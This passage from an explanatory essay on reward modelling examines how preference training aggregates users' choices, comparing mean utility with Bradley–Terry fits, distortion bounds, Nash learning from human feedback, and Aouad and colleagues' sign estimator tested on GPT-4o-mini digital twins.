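so a mean-utility target rejects the option. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the users who gain choose the option 73.1% of the time, and those who lose choose it 4.7% of the time. The expected share of choices in its favour is

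$$0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.047\approx0.526$$

Standard preference training predicts a share of 52.6% by scoring the option about 0.10 above the alternative, so it picks the option with the lower average utility.

The table compares this group of users with two others.

| Users | Mean utility of the option | Expected share of choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% |
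| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% |
| Everyone gains 0.104 | +0.104 | 52.6% |

Raising the loss from 3 to 10 barely changes the choices, because the users who lose already reject the option nearly every time. The first and last rows are more troubling because they produce exactly the same data, even though the option leaves one group worse off on average and the other better off. If each user answers once and anonymously, no method of analysis can tell the two groups apart, however many users there are.

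With a loss of 3, the average and the choices give different results whenever between 66% and 75% of users gain from the option. As the loss grows, the upper limit approaches 100%, while the lower limit stays below 69%.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that the average is right here, because the utilities are measured in units of choice noise. A loss of 3 means only that a user rejects the option about 95% of the time, which doesn't by itself make the loss three times as important as another user's gain of 1. If a designer instead gave every user's utilities the same range, as relative utilitarianism does, the option would win by 70 to 30.

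An earlier alignment paper, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), illustrates this problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

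Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference training ranks responses by Borda score when annotators differ in ways that the data doesn't record. But Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that others had stated the general result before 2023. They also point out that developers who replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label get a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. An and Du (2026) conclude more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function acts as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences.

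The 2023 paper also proved that even unlimited comparison data can't always determine which response has the higher average utility. It showed that standard training ranks responses correctly if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, provided that distribution meets a mild condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution requirement, because students disagree much more about the grant's value than about the value of most other advice.

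### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much harm this lack of information can do. They scale every user's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and use the Bradley–Terry model with each gap in utility multiplied by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes users more likely to pick the better response. At $\beta=5$, a user picks the better response 99% of the time when the gap in utility is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.1.

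The proof uses a population in which every comparison is evenly split. Suppose there are 100 responses and $\beta=5$. Just under 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When A is compared with another response, the few users who strongly prefer A exactly offset the many who mildly prefer the other, so each response wins half the time. Comparisons among the other 99 responses also split evenly, because no user prefers one to another.

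A has a mean utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the data would look the same if any other response had the higher mean, so a developer can only guess. A random guess has an expected mean utility of about 0.08, so the best response has roughly 2.5 times the mean utility the developer can expect.

Gölz and colleagues call this ratio distortion. When each user answers one question, they prove that no method can guarantee a ratio below

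$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta=5$. The bound approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. Over a small range of gaps, the curve that relates utility to choice is almost straight, so the share of choices tracks the average difference in utility. Noisy answers therefore preserve more information about the average than decisive ones do, though a developer needs many more of them.

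Standard preference training has a weaker guarantee. At $\beta=5$, its worst-case ratio is above 2.53 and at most 6.4. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a model to produce a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its guarantee still holds when developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, as they usually do. Under such a limit, the worst-case ratio for standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

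All of this assumes that developers can't link enough answers to the same user. If they could ask one identified user about each pair many times, they could infer the differences between that user's utilities from how often the user chose each option, then average those differences across users. Human annotators would find this tedious, but personas can easily answer the same question many times. The citizens' assembly uses each persona only once, which recreates the conditions in which averages are hardest to recover.

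Partial remedies exist for human data. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator, or a choice of the best of three responses, are enough to recover the average under certain assumptions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the time people take to choose can also make it recoverable.

The 2026 paper models choosing as a process in which evidence builds up to a threshold, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. This doesn't help with personas that reply with a single letter, because their response time doesn't depend on how strongly they prefer an option.

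### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average utility from anonymous choices under an extra assumption. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and treat a user's utility as a weighted sum of those features. Averaging the users' utilities then means averaging their weights.

Suppose that responses differ only in detail and friendliness. Half the users give detail a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, and the other half give detail a weight of 0 and friendliness a weight of 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for friendliness, so average utility depends only on detail.

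Standard training gets this wrong. Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between responses follow a bell curve, the standard fit multiplies each user's weights by the average variance of that user's answers before averaging. This variance is highest for a user who answers at random and almost zero for one who always answers decisively. If detail and friendliness vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is about 0.14 for the first group and 0.21 for the second, whose preferences are milder. The fit therefore gives friendliness about 23% as much weight as detail, although friendliness should have no weight.

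Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that the multiplier shrinks in proportion as a user's preferences get stronger, so the user's influence levels off above zero. This is less extreme than their conclusion that the users with the strongest preferences lose all influence in the limit.

Standard training fits scores to predict the share of users who choose each response. The sign estimator instead adds a point whenever the chosen response has the higher score and subtracts a point whenever it doesn't, regardless of the gap between the scores. For a single pair, the total is highest when the response with the majority of recorded choices has the higher score.

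This recovers the ranking by average utility if users' preferences are symmetric around the average. Let $t$ be the average difference in utility between two responses and $t+e$ be one user's difference. Symmetry means that $e$ and $-e$ are equally common.

1. If $t=0$, users with differences of $e$ and $-e$ choose the first response with probabilities that add up to 1. They balance each other, so the overall share is exactly one half.
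2. Raising $t$ makes every user more likely to choose the first response.
3. The share is therefore above one half exactly when the average difference is positive.

Suppose one response is better than another by 0.2 in detail but worse by 1 in friendliness. The difference in utility is 1.4 for the first group and −1 for the second, so the average is 0.2. About 53.6% of choices favour the more detailed response, so the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the average does. The standard fit ranks it lower because it wrongly gives weight to friendliness.

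The 70/30 example isn't symmetric, because the users who gain are 1.2 above the average and those who lose are 2.8 below it. Since 52.6% of choices favour the option, the sign estimator picks it, just as standard training does. The estimator therefore doesn't solve the problem that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it.

Symmetry also removes much of the reason for preferring averages to votes, because the response with the higher average utility then wins the majority of recorded choices in every pair. If the scores can take any values and all pairs are equally common, the sign estimator amounts to Kemeny's voting rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. The estimator is still useful when developers have data on only a few pairs and must generalise to the rest. Many standard economic models also assume symmetric preferences, but the assumption excludes cases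 like the Pell Grant, where a minority has much more at stake.

### The test on digital twins

To test the estimator, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose average utility they knew. They used 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini read a summary of a twin's survey answers and chose the answer that would be more helpful to that person. They recorded the model's exact probability of choosing each answer, which carries more information than a single vote. They then fitted 2,880 feature weights to each of the 200 twins.

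Aouad and colleagues used the unweighted average of those 200 sets of weights as the truth. Unlike the target in the citizens' assembly, this one is a mean utility, because each persona has its own utility function and counts equally. They then simulated choices from the fitted utilities, pooled the choices, and checked how closely each method recovered the average.

| Measure | Standard training | Sign estimator |
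|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |

An angle of 0° means the weights are correct up to a common factor, and 90° means they are unrelated to the true weights. The sign estimator's weights are still far off, but they rank most pairs correctly, probably because the answers differ mainly in features on which its weights agree with the true ones.

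The twins' preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even when its assumption fails. Its advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the twins' differences. With 12 times the original variance, standard training ranked 18.2% of pairs incorrectly, compared with 11.2% for the sign estimator. Aouad and colleagues also tried a method that uses the users' identities to sort them into types. With two types, it beat standard training but not the sign estimator. It did worse with three or five types than with two.

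These results are about recovering an average the researchers had already calculated. They don't show that the average matches what real people want, and digital twins predict individuals only weakly. The test was also fairly easy, because two randomly chosen twins differed by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing an answer. The result could be different for a population with a large minority that strongly disagreed.

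Even when personas have equal weights, the selection of twins also affects how much weight the average gives to different people in the population. Aouad and colleagues sorted the survey participants into 100 clusters and took the most central member of each, then chose another 100 participants at random. Each cluster contributes one central member regardless of its size, so people with unusual answers probably have more influence than they would in a random sample.

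A researcher who already has each persona's utilities can average them directly and doesn't need the sign estimator. Direct averaging also respects unanimity: if every persona gives one response a higher utility than another, that response has the higher mean. Pooled fits can violate unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, when a score must be a weighted sum of features, standard training can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

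### Utilities of sure outcomes

In an appendix, Aouad and colleagues add symmetric treatment of users to the premises of Harsanyi's theorem and conclude that social welfare must be the unweighted sum of utilities, but they don't say what makes the users' scales comparable. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead keep a separate weight for each person in their formulas, so a designer has to choose the weights openly.

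A footnote in the same appendix acknowledges that the utilities from Aouad and colleagues concern sure outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. This matters because a chatbot's behaviour is a lottery, in that the same prompt can produce different answers, each with some probability. The training objective in the appendix scores a chatbot by the expected utility of its answers, so it takes expectations of utilities that come only from choices between fixed answers.

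Suppose every twin's fitted utility is 0 for a useless answer, 1 for an adequate one and 2.2 for an excellent one. A chatbot that gives useless and excellent answers equally often has an expected utility of 1.1, so it ranks above a chatbot that always gives adequate answers. But the fitted numbers reflect only how consistently the twins choose one answer over another. If all the twins were cautious, each might prefer the chatbot that always gives adequate answers, and the ranking by average utility would contradict their unanimous preference.

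The sign estimator doesn't close this gap. When utilities are weighted sums of features, it can recover the average up to a common factor, which preserves the relative sizes of the differences between answers but leaves them in units of noise. For more general utilities, it recovers only the order of the answers, which doesn't determine whether an even chance of the best and worst answers is better than a middling answer for sure. Aouad and colleagues could test for the problem by asking the twins to choose between a reliable chatbot and an erratic one with stated odds, and checking whether the fitted utilities predict their choices.
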